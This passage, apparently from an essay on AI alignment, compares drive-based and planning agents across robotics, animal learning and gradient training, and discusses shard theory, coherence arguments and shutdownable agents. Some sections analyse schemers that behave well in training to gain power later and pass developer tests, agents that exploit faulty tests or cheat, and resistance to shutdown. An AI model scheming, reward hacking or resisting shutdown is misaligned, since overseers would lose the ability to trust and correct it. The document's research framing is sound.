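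The figure of 50,000 units for learning assumes that the robot learns by trial and error. A robot that already has a planner can save the first plan it makes, using about 1,000 units. From the second encounter onward, storing the plan then takes fewer units in total than planning again each time. The robot can still go wrong if it uses the saved plan after the situation has changed.

### Plans that arrive too late

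Sense-plan-act robots sometimes finished a plan only after their surroundings had changed. If relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, the chance of at least one during a planning time of $T$ seconds is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

With 0.5 changes per second, a plan that takes two seconds is out of date 63 per cent of the time.

| Time to choose | Chance that the choice is out of date |
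|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 0.5% |
| 0.1 seconds | 5% |
| 1 second | 39% |
| 2 seconds | 63% |
| 10 seconds | 99% |

If the robot throws away each outdated plan and starts again, a two-second planner needs an average of 2.7 attempts, or about five and a half seconds, to finish one that is still current. A ten-second planner needs about 148 attempts, or 25 minutes.

A change is relevant only if it would alter the best action. A person walking down a corridor affects how the robot should steer, but usually not which room it should search next. A slow planner can therefore still choose rooms while faster behaviours steer, as in the three-layer robots.

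Stored responses go out of date in a different way. If someone parks a trolley in the corridor, an avoidance drive responds as soon as the robot senses it. But if the kitchen moves to another floor, a robot following a learned route keeps going to the old one, while a planner can choose a new route as soon as someone corrects its map. Stored responses therefore cope well with rapid changes of a familiar kind, but planners are better at handling changes to the world's layout or the agent's task.

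### Habits and planning in animals

Animals seem to use both stored responses and planning. In the devaluation experiments, moderately trained rats press the lever less once the food it delivers has lost its value, but extensively trained rats keep pressing. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain uses whichever method produces the less uncertain estimate.

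Both parts of their model estimate the chance $Q(s,a)$ of eventually getting the reward if the animal takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then chooses as well as possible. If $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, then before the end of the task

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The planning part learns $T$ and which final states bring a reward, then calculates $Q$ by searching through what could happen. The habit part stores only a value of $Q$ for each action in each state, and adjusts it towards the stored values for the states that follow. When the food's value changes, the planning part's estimate for the lever changes at once, whereas the habit part has to go through the task again to update its estimate.

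Each part also estimates its own uncertainty, and the animal acts on the value from the less uncertain part. Daw and colleagues assumed that every step of search adds some error, because a brain can't search thoroughly. They also assumed that the task might change, so old experience gradually becomes less useful.

In one simulation, a rat had to press a lever and then go to a food tray. At first, planning gave less uncertain estimates of each action's value because it made better use of limited experience. With more training, the habit system's estimates became more certain than planning's for pressing the lever. Planning's estimates stayed more certain for going to the tray, which was one step closer to the food and so needed less search. When two actions led to two different foods, planning kept control of both actions even after long training, because the rat had less experience of each.

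Real rats show the same pattern, although the evidence about the tray is weaker. Studies of brain damage also suggest that each system can work without the other. Rats with damage affecting the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits, stay sensitive to devaluation after long training. Damage to some other areas, including part of the prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation.

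The model explains when rats switch, but the explanation depends on the assumed search error, and Daw and colleagues did not try to match exact pressing rates. They also stress that both systems pursue the same reward. A habit in this model is therefore a stored response that serves this shared aim, not a drive with its own aim. After devaluation, a habit can still look like a separate drive because the rat keeps working for food it no longer wants.

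Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, based the choice on time instead. In their model, the animal deliberates about an action only if

$$\text{VPI} > \bar{R}\,\tau$$

where VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much the animal expects to gain from learning the action's exact value, $\bar R$ is the reward it has recently been getting per second, and $\tau$ is how long deliberation takes.

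Suppose the cup robot has learned that searching the east wing is worth 10 points. The west wing is equally likely to be worth 5 or 13, an average of 9. If the robot knew which, it would switch to the west wing half the time and gain 3 points each time, or 1.5 on average. If finding out takes two seconds of thinking and the robot usually earns half a point per second, it gives up 1 point to think, so thinking is worthwhile. If it usually earns one point per second, it gives up 2, so it should go east without thinking. If the west wing could only be worth 8.5 or 9.5, thinking would not help, however fast it was, because the robot would go east either way.

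Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever task 3,000 times with 40 training trials and with 240. After 40 trials the simulated animal was still deliberating, so it cut back on pressing as soon as the food lost its value. In the longer version, the animal stopped deliberating after almost 100 trials, and devaluing the food did not immediately change its pressing. But since no food arrived during the test, the average reward gradually fell. The animal then gave up less reward by taking time to deliberate, and it eventually began to do so again.

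The model also fits evidence about speed. Rats in a maze often pause at a junction and look both ways, but they do this much less after long training. People who have not practised a task take longer to respond when there are more options, and practice removes the difference. The model reproduces both effects of practice, but its delay grows in proportion to the number of options, while the delay in experiments grows more slowly, with the logarithm of that number.

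Keramati and colleagues predict that an animal with long experience of two actions that earn different foods will go on deliberating if the foods are about equally attractive, but form a habit if one is clearly better. In the model of Daw and colleagues, the relative value of the foods does not affect whether the animal forms a habit. Keramati and colleagues assume that deliberation gives perfect information, which they acknowledge may be false when the task has just changed.

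Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, argue that a goal-directed process chooses between single actions and whole habitual sequences, so habits and planning don't compete in the way described above. For example, the cup robot might decide to go to the kitchen and then follow its usual route without reconsidering each turn. The robot needs no separate arbiter, because its planner decides when to use a habit.

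### Conditions that favour each side

| Condition | Which it favours | Example for the cup robot |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent repetition | Stored responses | It takes the same route to the kitchen hundreds of times |
| Time pressure | Stored responses | Someone steps out in front of it |
| A poor model | Stored responses | It can't predict how people will move in a crowded lobby |
| Novelty | Planning | It has to work in a building it knows only from a floor plan |
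| Irreversible moves | Planning | A door will lock behind it |
| Long horizons | Planning | It has to charge now in order to finish a job this evening |
| Changing tasks | Planning | It collects cups one day and delivers post the next |

Irreversible moves are a problem for trial and error because the agent has to make a mistake before it can learn from it. A robot that learns about stairs by falling down them may not survive the fall. A planner with an adequate model can predict the fall. A stored response also works if someone else has already learned it. For example, a programmer can protect the robot with a simple rule about edges.

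Long horizons make trial and error slow. If only one sequence of ten moves brings a reward, and there are four options at each move, a robot that tries sequences at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. A planner can search the same sequences without moving, but it needs a good model because errors accumulate as predictions reach further ahead, as *Planning in Subsumption Architectures* (Chalfant, 1993) points out. If each predicted step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a ten-step prediction will be right throughout only 60 per cent of the time, and a twenty-step prediction 36 per cent. Chalfant's solution was to keep the distant parts of a plan rough and fill in the details shortly before the robot needs them.

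An agent that relies on stored responses needs more of them when its tasks change. A robot that does 50 tasks in a building, and can face 1,000 situations in each, might need 50,000 responses, one for each combination. A planner can use the same model of the building for every task and change only how it scores outcomes.

These conditions often occur together. The first time the cup robot encounters a fire, it has no learned response and little time to plan. The best solution may be to plan for fires beforehand and store the result, as people do with fire drills.

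## Which organization gradient training favours

Limits on time and memory affect trained agents as much as hand-built ones. A planner that needs two seconds to steer around a moving person will hit people, whether a programmer wrote it or gradient training produced it. If the training environment includes moving people and collisions reduce reward, training will tend to replace that planner with something faster.

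Some of the engineers' other reasons don't apply to training. They wanted robots that were easy to debug and had few settings to tune, but gradient training adjusts billions of weights without anyone having to understand them. Hartley and Pipitone's complaint that small changes meant redesigning the whole controller also matters less, because training adjusts all the parts together.

Trained drives can also share parts, whereas hand-written drives usually had their own inputs and rules. In a network, one circuit (a group of weights that together compute something) can detect people and pass the result to the collecting drive, the charging drive and anything else that uses it. A trained bundle can therefore be smaller and better coordinated than a hand-built one, which weakens the case for a planner.

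### One update, step by step

Developers often train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it turned out better than usual. To see what this does to drives, suppose the cup robot adds up its drives' scores, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$, and picks actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{\sum_i w_i d_i(o,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\sum_i w_i d_i(o,a')}}$$

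The robot takes action $a$ and collects a total reward $R$, where its usual total is $b$. Each drive's weight then changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,(R-b)\Big[d_i(o,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid o)\, d_i(o,a')\Big]$$

The difference $R-b$ is the advantage, and the square bracket measures how much more the drive favoured this action than the robot's average action.

Say the robot reaches a junction and is equally likely to turn left or right. The collecting drive gives left a score of 1 and right a score of 0, and by chance so does a second drive, which steers towards windows. The avoidance drive gives left 0 and right 1, and the charging drive is inactive. The robot turns left and gets 2 points more than usual. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the collecting drive's weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, the avoidance drive's weight falls by 0.1, and the charging drive's weight stays the same.

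The window drive also gains 0.1, although the reward was for cups. A planner inside the network that favoured turning left would have gained in the same way. Real networks have no list of drives with one weight each, but training still raises each weight if a slight increase would have made the successful action more likely.

Over many updates, small differences at the start can become large. The research group Geodesic (2026), in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, studied this with a few whole strategies in place of single actions. If an agent uses strategy $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its episodes and earns $r_i$ from it, and its average reward is $\bar r$, the strategy's strength grows at a rate proportional to

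$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Suppose the robot wanders aimlessly in 70 per cent of episodes for no reward, heads for windows in 20 per cent and heads for cups in 10 per cent. The cups are all by windows, so both strategies earn 1 point. They have the same advantage, but the window strategy gets twice the boost because the robot uses it twice as often. Solving the equations shows that by the time wandering has dropped to 1 per cent of episodes, the robot heads for windows in about 92 per cent and for cups in only about 7 per cent, down from 10 per cent, even though the cup strategy always earned full reward.

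If the two strategies start out equal, chance can determine which one prevails, because real training estimates the update from a limited number of episodes. Geodesic found that whichever strategy the agent happened to use more in the first few episodes could take over.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner based shard theory on this kind of learning. A shard is much like a context-dependent drive that past reward has strengthened. In an example from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), someone's reward centre activates when they see a friend smile. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke.

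*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) describes a baby who gets a lollipop into his mouth largely by accident. The sugar sets off an inborn reward circuit, which strengthens whatever the brain was doing in the last half minute or so, including reaching for a red disc. Later the baby cries at random, and someone brings a lollipop close enough for him to see. Now reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching, and the two become linked. Reward also strengthens random twitches, but much less, because they don't reliably come before sugar.

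Udell concludes that a simple learner will pick up many proxies for reward, because anything that helped a little during training gets some credit. Shards can share detectors and work from one model of the world, or each can have its own detectors. A small shard may be only a fixed movement with a trigger, but a large one can plan.

The theory's account of people has gaps. Older and wiser people are better at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, and Udell could not explain how, since the inborn reward circuit has no access to what they have learned. Critics also pointed out that many human values are partly heritable. Pope and Turner's supporters can reply that genes may affect how someone learns without containing the value itself. A more basic problem for work on AI is that in 2022 nobody had defined a shard precisely enough to identify and count shards in a network.

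### Whether agents learn to want reward

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training on reward usually won't produce a planner that wants reward, which he calls a reward optimizer. He uses the term to mean an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

His example is an AI that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button. Each press strengthens the computations that make the AI recognize rubbish and pick it up. If the AI later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but no earlier press strengthened a tendency to try to get the button pressed. If it now plans towards a tidy room, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would turn it into an AI that no longer tidies.

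An early version of the essay described reward as strengthening the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The correction matters because an update can strengthen a circuit that favoured the right action but had little influence on the robot's choice, like the window drive at the junction.

Turner argues in the essay that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. He notes that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly want other things. Training also selects equally strongly for any proxy that always goes with reward, such as reaching red objects when the goal is the only red thing in the room.

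This reply gets weaker as training becomes more varied. Goals may be red in one room and blue in another, so fewer features correlate with reward across all environments. Turner allows that if the tasks are as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thinking about reward might be reinforced by all of them, while each specialized skill is reinforced only by its own task. But he adds that training would reinforce doing the rewarded activities just as much.

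Theorems also guarantee that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. The theorems assume that the agent tries everything often enough, and Turner points out that a real agent can't. A person who never tries cocaine doesn't learn to seek it, however rewarding it would be.

Turner's argument that thoughts about reward come too late applies better to a robot than to a language model, which has trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If the model already reasons about how its work will be scored, an update can strengthen that reasoning from the first episode. Turner has accepted this point but still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning alone won't produce a reward optimizer.

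Even if Turner is right, training could still produce a unified planner rather than a bundle of drives. One example is an AI that doesn't want reward but plans everything it does around keeping rooms tidy.

### Three ways to earn top reward

*Physics of RL* (2026), a post that models how reward-seeking grows, starts from the behavioral selection model. In this model, a pattern of thought inside an AI gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. The pattern might be a simple reflex or an elaborate plan.

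Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another AI that judges the program's quality. Three quite different agents could all earn the maximum:

| Agent | Why it passes the tests and pleases the judge |
|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It wants reward, or something very close to it, such as training it into a model that developers will use |
| Schemer | It wants something later, such as power after release, and needs to do well in training to get there |
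| Optimal kludge | It has separate drives for passing tests, writing tidy code and so on, with weights that together produce the best score |

A fitness-seeker or schemer that has the same aim in every situation is a unified planner, and a kludge is a bundle of drives. Training on reward alone can't favour one over the other as long as they behave identically.

Developers can select further by testing the finished agent, for example by offering it a high score for doing something plainly harmful. An agent that wants only reward would take the offer, and the developers would then retrain or discard it. Some kludges would also fail the test. A competent schemer would probably refuse because it wants to remain in use, so testing can remove other bad agents and leave the schemer.

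The intended agent, which follows instructions because the developers want it to, may not be among the agents that earn the most reward. If the tests for a coding task contain an error, an agent that exploits it scores higher than one that writes the program properly. But training usually stops before reward reaches its maximum, and an agent that never tries the exploit can't learn it. The outcome therefore depends on which patterns training can easily reach, as well as which would eventually earn the most reward.

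### What decides between them

Drives have an advantage in speed, which matters because a network has a fixed number of layers to compute each step and developers may also penalize long written reasoning. A drive can go straight from "the test failed" to "read the error message", while a schemer first has to work out why passing tests will help it later. A fitness-seeker skips some of that reasoning but still has to work out what earns reward.

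A kludge's speed advantage is smaller if the planner also has habits. Like the rats that chose between whole habitual sequences, the planner can let a fast circuit handle familiar work and reason only when something unusual comes up. It then acts almost as quickly as a kludge, provided it can tell when to override the habit.

Simplicity often favours one aim, since a network may need fewer weights to represent "get reward" than to represent a separate drive for every type of task. However, a planner also has to learn to make predictions and compare them. If that takes as many weights as 60 drives, a planner is the simpler solution for 100 types of task but not for 20. A language model that already predicts a great deal about the world might need very few extra weights to plan, and then the planner could be simpler even for 20.

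Another argument is based on counting possible goals. Only a few aims amount to wanting reward, but a schemer could want almost anything in the long run, so there are vastly more possible schemers than fitness-seekers. On this argument, if training picked at random among agents with top reward, it would probably pick a schemer. But the same method suggests that kludges should be even more numerous. If a kludge has 100 drives that could each take two forms, there are $2^{100}$ possible kludges, about $10^{30}$. Training doesn't pick at random, so we can't use these counts to predict its result unless we also know how easy each kind of agent is to reach.

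Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, affects what later training can easily produce. In Geodesic's model, if two motives lead to the same rewarded behaviour, training increases the lead of the one that was more common at the start. Geodesic simulated an aligned and a misaligned motive that succeeded equally often in training. The runs looked identical during training, but the agents behaved well in new situations only if the aligned motive had started out more common.

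A behaviour that starts out more common is eventually replaced by one that earns more reward. Geodesic also simulated an agent that could do tasks properly, which succeeded 80 per cent of the time, or cheat, which always succeeded. When cheating was rare at the start, the agent first learned to do the tasks properly, but with enough further training it ended up cheating.

A single gradient update can also strengthen several motives. Geodesic suggests that an agent may then have no single reason for what it does. Such an agent would be a bundle of drives even if all its motives favoured the same action throughout training.

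The order of learning is harder to assess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) examined AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. A few positions came up extremely often and most came up rarely, roughly as words do in a language. A conference abstract on the same research, *Scaling laws and Zipf's law in AlphaZero*, reports that the program learned the most frequent positions first.

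If agents in general learn this way, they should first acquire drives for common situations. An early drive can then prevent an agent from learning a better strategy. For example, a coding agent that gets caught cheating a few times may stop trying to cheat, and so never discover a subtler way to cheat that would have earned more reward. But frequency can also help a general circuit. If an agent trains equally on 100 types of task, a circuit that is useful in all of them gets practice 100 times as often as a drive specialized for one.

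### One circuit against a hundred drives

New training environments might favour general motives, because an agent that meets a new type of task has no drive for it yet. If a general circuit can already work out what would earn reward, that circuit produces the successful actions and training reinforces it.

In an invented example, an agent trains for one episode in each of 100 environments, and each environment has its own drive. In every episode, the local drive gains 1 unit of strength and the general circuit, which is active in every environment, gains 0.1. At the end, each drive has 1 unit and the general circuit has 10, so the general circuit is ten times as strong as the local drive in any of the environments. The drives have 100 units in total, but they never all act at once. With fewer than ten environments, each drive would still be stronger than the general circuit.

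This assumes that what the general circuit learns in one environment is fully useful in the others. If only a fraction $c$ carries over, its strength in any one environment is

$$0.1\,(1 + 99c)$$

which exceeds the local drive's 1 unit only if $c$ is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The general circuit also gets no credit if the drives already earn full reward in all 100 environments, because every episode then earns the usual reward and the advantage is zero.

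Developers may also add environments one at a time. Suppose the agent trains in each until it earns full reward, which happens when the local drive and the general circuit have a combined strength of 5.5:

| Environment | Local drive when training there ends | General circuit at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 3rd | 4.13 | 1.37 |
| 8th | 2.57 | 2.93 |
| 20th | 0.82 | 4.68 |
| 100th | 0.00 | 5.50 |

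From the eighth environment on, the general circuit is stronger than the new drive. By the hundredth, the agent hardly learns a new drive. But nothing in this example removes the old drives. If the agent returns to the first environment, the drive it learned there still has 5 units of strength, compared with 5.5 for the general circuit, so the agent is a mixture of drives and a general circuit.

An agent trained in only three environments would end up mainly with drives. The same could happen with thousands of tasks if developers score them all in a handful of ways, such as automatic tests and a single AI judge, because one motive for each way of scoring may be enough to earn full reward.

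*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. It compares reward-seeking, in which the agent reasons about reward, with a separate local skill in each environment, and lets both improve with practice. More environments favoured reward-seeking if it worked better than the local skills on average at the start and carried over between environments at least as well. Each time the initial probability of reward-seeking halved, the number of environments it needed to win grew by roughly the same factor.

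The post itself describes the assumptions as possibly unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the agent do the task while thinking about reward. If reward-seeking relied on the same local skills, it might add little and take extra time. Another problem, raised in a reader's comment on *Physics of RL*, is that a skill can carry over widely without being a motive. Arithmetic is useful in many environments, but learning it doesn't make an agent want anything.

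### When networks stop memorizing

Experiments on small networks show that a general method can replace stored answers. One task is to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network trained on some of the possible sums often gets all of those right while still failing on the others. After much more training, it fairly suddenly starts to answer new sums correctly too. Researchers call this grokking.

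In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained grokking in terms of efficiency. Training usually penalizes large weights, so it favours circuits that produce confident answers with small weights. A memorizing circuit stores every sum separately, so it becomes less efficient as the number of sums grows. A circuit that does the addition is slower to learn, but its efficiency stays about the same as sums are added. Above a critical number of sums, the adding circuit is more efficient and gradually replaces the memorizing one.

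Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had learned to add and training them further on fewer sums than the critical number. The networks went back to memorizing, and their accuracy on new sums collapsed. So a network can lose a general method it has learned if later training is too narrow.

Grokking also changes the outcome of the credit example, where the general circuit gained nothing once the drives earned full reward. In the adding networks, the general circuit could produce the training answers with smaller weights, so a penalty on large weights kept it growing even after the memorizing circuit had every answer right. A similar penalty in agent training could slowly weaken old drives that a general circuit has made unnecessary. How much this happens in large agents is uncertain, because developers use different penalties and stop training at different points.

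Whether a network learns a general method can also depend on how varied its training tasks are. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to apply a linear rule to a new case after seeing a few examples of it. When training included few different rules, the networks behaved as if they were picking the best match from a memorized list. Above a threshold number of rules, they could also work out rules they had never seen, about as well as a standard statistical method.

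These results support the part of the argument about stored responses, since they show that enough variety can make a network replace many separate answers with one general method. They are much weaker evidence about aims, because the network had the same aim throughout, to give the right answer. A robot could replace 100 memorized routes with one way of finding routes and still have separate drives for cups, charging and avoiding people.

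### One model of the world, several aims

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at many long tasks must contain a model of its world, which supports the same conclusion. A collection of narrow reflexes without such a model can't reach that level of competence, however it is trained.

But the agent in the theorem receives its goals from outside, so its success doesn't show what it would do, or how many aims it would have, if nobody gave it a goal. The cup robot's drives could all use the same excellent map, the collecting drive to find routes to cups and the charging drive to find routes to the dock. Udell's shards with shared detectors would be organized this way.

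*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) distinguishes two ways an advanced AI could combine several aims. In a weighted compromise, the AI trades them off in every situation, which makes it a unified planner with several terms in its score. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one aim in some contexts and another elsewhere, without balancing them.

Kokotajlo illustrates the if-else kind with a company that maximizes profit but would drop everything to help if a disaster struck nearby and people begged for aid. A company that weighed profit against disaster relief would donate some of its profits to relief elsewhere before any disaster struck nearby, or at least prepare for one.

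An AI might keep a drive it acquired early in training. Kokotajlo suggests that if an AI learned on thousands of video games with a score on the screen, a score counter in its messaging program might later distract it from office work. The counter would trigger a drive to make the number go up, even though the AI planned competently towards something else the rest of the time.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely each kind of compromise was to feature prominently in Agent-3, a fictional AI that does the work of research engineers. They gave if-else compromises 80, 90 and 80 per cent, and weighted ones 40, 90 and 80 per cent. These are personal guesses. Each person's two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because one AI could have both kinds. It might weigh speed against quality in all its programming, which is a weighted compromise, and also switch to a different aim whenever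 a score counter appears, which is an if-else one.

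## Whether a bundle of drives tends to become one goal

An agent that comes out of training as a bundle of drives might not stay one. According to a long-standing argument in AI alignment, conflicts between drives waste resources, so a capable agent will come to act as if it had a single goal.

### The coherence argument

Suppose the cup robot can wait at dock A, B or C, and its three drives vote on where to go. The collecting drive ranks the docks A, B, C, the charging drive ranks them B, C, A, and the avoidance drive ranks them C, A, B. The robot then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one.

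If every move uses 1 unit of battery, the robot uses 3 units going from dock A to C, then to B, and back to A, where it is ready to repeat the loop. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader who charged for such swaps could keep collecting money.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the general argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's preferences, the agent is liable to choose dominated strategies.
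2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function will fit their preferences.

A utility function is a score like the planner's $U$, and it fits an agent that always prefers the option with the higher expected score. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, staying at A dominates going round the docks. People who use the argument usually add that an agent with a utility function will pursue a goal, gather resources and resist shutdown.

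Thornley objects to the first premise. The most often cited theorem is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that a utility function represents an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. The axioms apply to preferences over gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
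| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C |
| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same |
| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse |

The theorem does not concern losses or dominated strategies. Thornley finds the same gap in the other theorems people cite. Some are about an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

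To show that violating the axioms leads to losses, each axiom needs its own money pump, and every pump rests on assumptions about how agents choose. Johan Gustafsson tried to build these pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), and claims compelling ones for the first three axioms but not for Continuity.

Continuity matters for bundles of drives because a strict priority rule violates it. A robot that puts avoiding people above everything else won't accept even a tiny risk of a collision for any number of extra cups. No utility function of the usual kind fits that robot's preferences. But it still ranks all its options consistently, so no series of swaps, each of which it prefers, can bring it back to where it started.

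Completeness matters even more. As Thornley points out, Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms all assume it.

### Options an agent can't compare

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg makes it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. It may still have to pick one, but it can do so arbitrarily.

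A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar and trades them for the album, since it doesn't prefer them to the album. Then it trades the album for the egg alone. It has lost a dollar without ever acting against its preferences.

But it could also have refused either swap without acting against its preferences. Thornley therefore suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. An agent that had given up the egg and the dollar would keep the album. The policy blocks every pump of this type. Thornley also shows that the policy never makes the agent go against a preference, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead.

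Gustafsson replies that a rational agent considers only what it can still get, so an agent holding the album has no reason to refuse the egg. The egg with the dollar is no longer on offer, and the egg alone is no worse than the album.

That may be right about rationality, but the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced AI will do. Training can reward a whole series of choices, so it can strengthen a habit of remembering rejected options whether or not the habit is rational. But the agent needs a memory to do this. If the cup robot's drives react only to current sensor readings, the robot has no record of the options it rejected.

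### A committee with a veto

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, once argued that a group of utility maximizers can avoid money pumps without being a utility maximizer itself. His main example was financial markets. He and David Lorell revisit the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) with an example in which the two of them share a pizza and either can veto a change of topping.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
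|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Every swap John and David accept makes both better off, so no series of swaps can take them back to where they started. Yet no utility function describes their joint choices. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse, so they keep whichever of the two they have. The same happens with anchovy and pepperoni. If this meant that the two toppings in each pair had equal utility, all three would be equal, but both John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

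Drives could work like such a committee too. The cup robot might change its route only if the new route was no worse for collecting cups, charging or avoiding people.

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded Wentworth that the committee is unstable because both members can gain from a contract. Under the contract, John would stop vetoing changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David would stop vetoing changes from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they get one offer per meal. Ten times they have mushroom and could switch to anchovy, and thirty times they have anchovy and could switch to pepperoni. If they accept every offer, John gains 50 points overall but David loses 10, so David won't sign.

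They can fix this by having David's promise take effect with a probability of one third. They then expect ten changes of each kind, so the amount of anchovy stays the same, ten mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni, and they each gain 10 points.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a group can make a contract like this whenever it prefers one option to another and can't compare either with a third. The group can keep gaining from such contracts until a utility function fits its preferences.

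The dispute is partly about what standard a capable system should be expected to meet. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker expects competent groups to take every certain gain, while the other replies that real groups usually manage only to avoid money pumps. The veto committee avoids money pumps but misses some certain gains.

The contract also requires both members to expect the same offers and to look far enough ahead to sign it, even though they judge each swap only by its immediate result. The cup robot's drives can't negotiate, but Wentworth and Lorell note that a designer, evolution or gradient training could adjust the members' preferences beforehand. The reward would then determine how the drives are traded off against each other, so the outcome would depend on what developers reward as well as on the drives themselves.

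### Whether gaps stay open

Sami Petersen defends incomplete preferences in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a rule for comparing whole plans instead of single swaps. An agent following this rule rejects any plan that is worse than another that is or was available, and picks freely among the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it doesn't know what will happen.

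The agent would therefore get the gains that the pizza committee missed. But if it can randomize, every plan that survives Petersen's test also gives the highest expected value of some weighted sum,

$$w\,u_{\text{John}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{David}}$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. Once it has picked a plan, it acts just as a unified planner with that sum as its score could have acted. A reader's comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes much the same objection, that the agent completes its preferences at the very start instead of gradually.

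Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay. This is a fair point about the mule's preferences, but for people dealing with an agent, what it does after choosing usually matters more than how freely it chose.

The gap can still matter when new options appear that the agent's plan didn't cover. Suppose the mule can compare any two bales and any two buckets, but never a bale with a bucket. After turning down a large bale, it will refuse a small one, so its earlier choices restrict it. But Petersen proves that the choice between the best bale and the best bucket stays open, however many choices the mule faces.

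Training doesn't have to push every agent towards complete preferences, and developers might even train an agent to have gaps in them. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. A cup robot like this would prefer ten cups to five whether it shuts down at noon or in the evening. It would have no preference between shutting down at noon and shutting down in the evening, which should leave it no reason to resist the off switch. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a reward for training such agents, which shrinks when an agent keeps choosing histories of the same length.

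### From coherent choices to one fixed goal

Even if the coherence argument succeeds and some utility function fits the agent's behaviour, the agent might not be a unified planner. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* points out that the agent need not use that function to choose its actions.

The argument also leaves open what the utility function is about. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that an agent can have preferences about its own actions as well as about the state of the world. A cup robot could refuse to force a locked door, whatever was behind it, and still be coherent. So coherence alone doesn't imply that an agent will do whatever gets the most cups.

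The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that writing on AI alignment often assumes a much more specific kind of mind, and named it the wrapper-mind. A wrapper-mind has one final goal, which it never changes by itself. An outermost layer of planning decides which of its abilities to use for that goal. Those abilities may include powerful planning towards smaller goals, but the outer layer always controls them.

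Defenders of this picture reply that the goal can be as complicated as human happiness. They think the danger is that the agent pursues its goal so hard that everything outside the goal suffers. This answers the complaint that nobody would want only paperclips, but it doesn't explain why an agent would have an outer layer with a fixed goal.

The main alternative to the wrapper-mind is a homeostatic agent, a bundle of drives that each switch off once the agent has enough of what that drive seeks. Defenders of the wrapper-mind argue that such an agent is really a maximizer if it also tries to avoid future shortages, because it can always make a shortage a little less likely.

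Whether a bundle of drives tends to become one goal depends on whether the drives have a stopping point. Suppose the cup robot has an 8 per cent chance of running flat this week, and each spare battery halves that chance. If its drive to collect batteries switches off at 1 per cent, the robot stops after three. A robot that plans for the lowest possible chance keeps collecting them unless something else in its score makes it stop. Both robots predict the future, so prediction alone doesn't lead a robot to collect batteries without limit.

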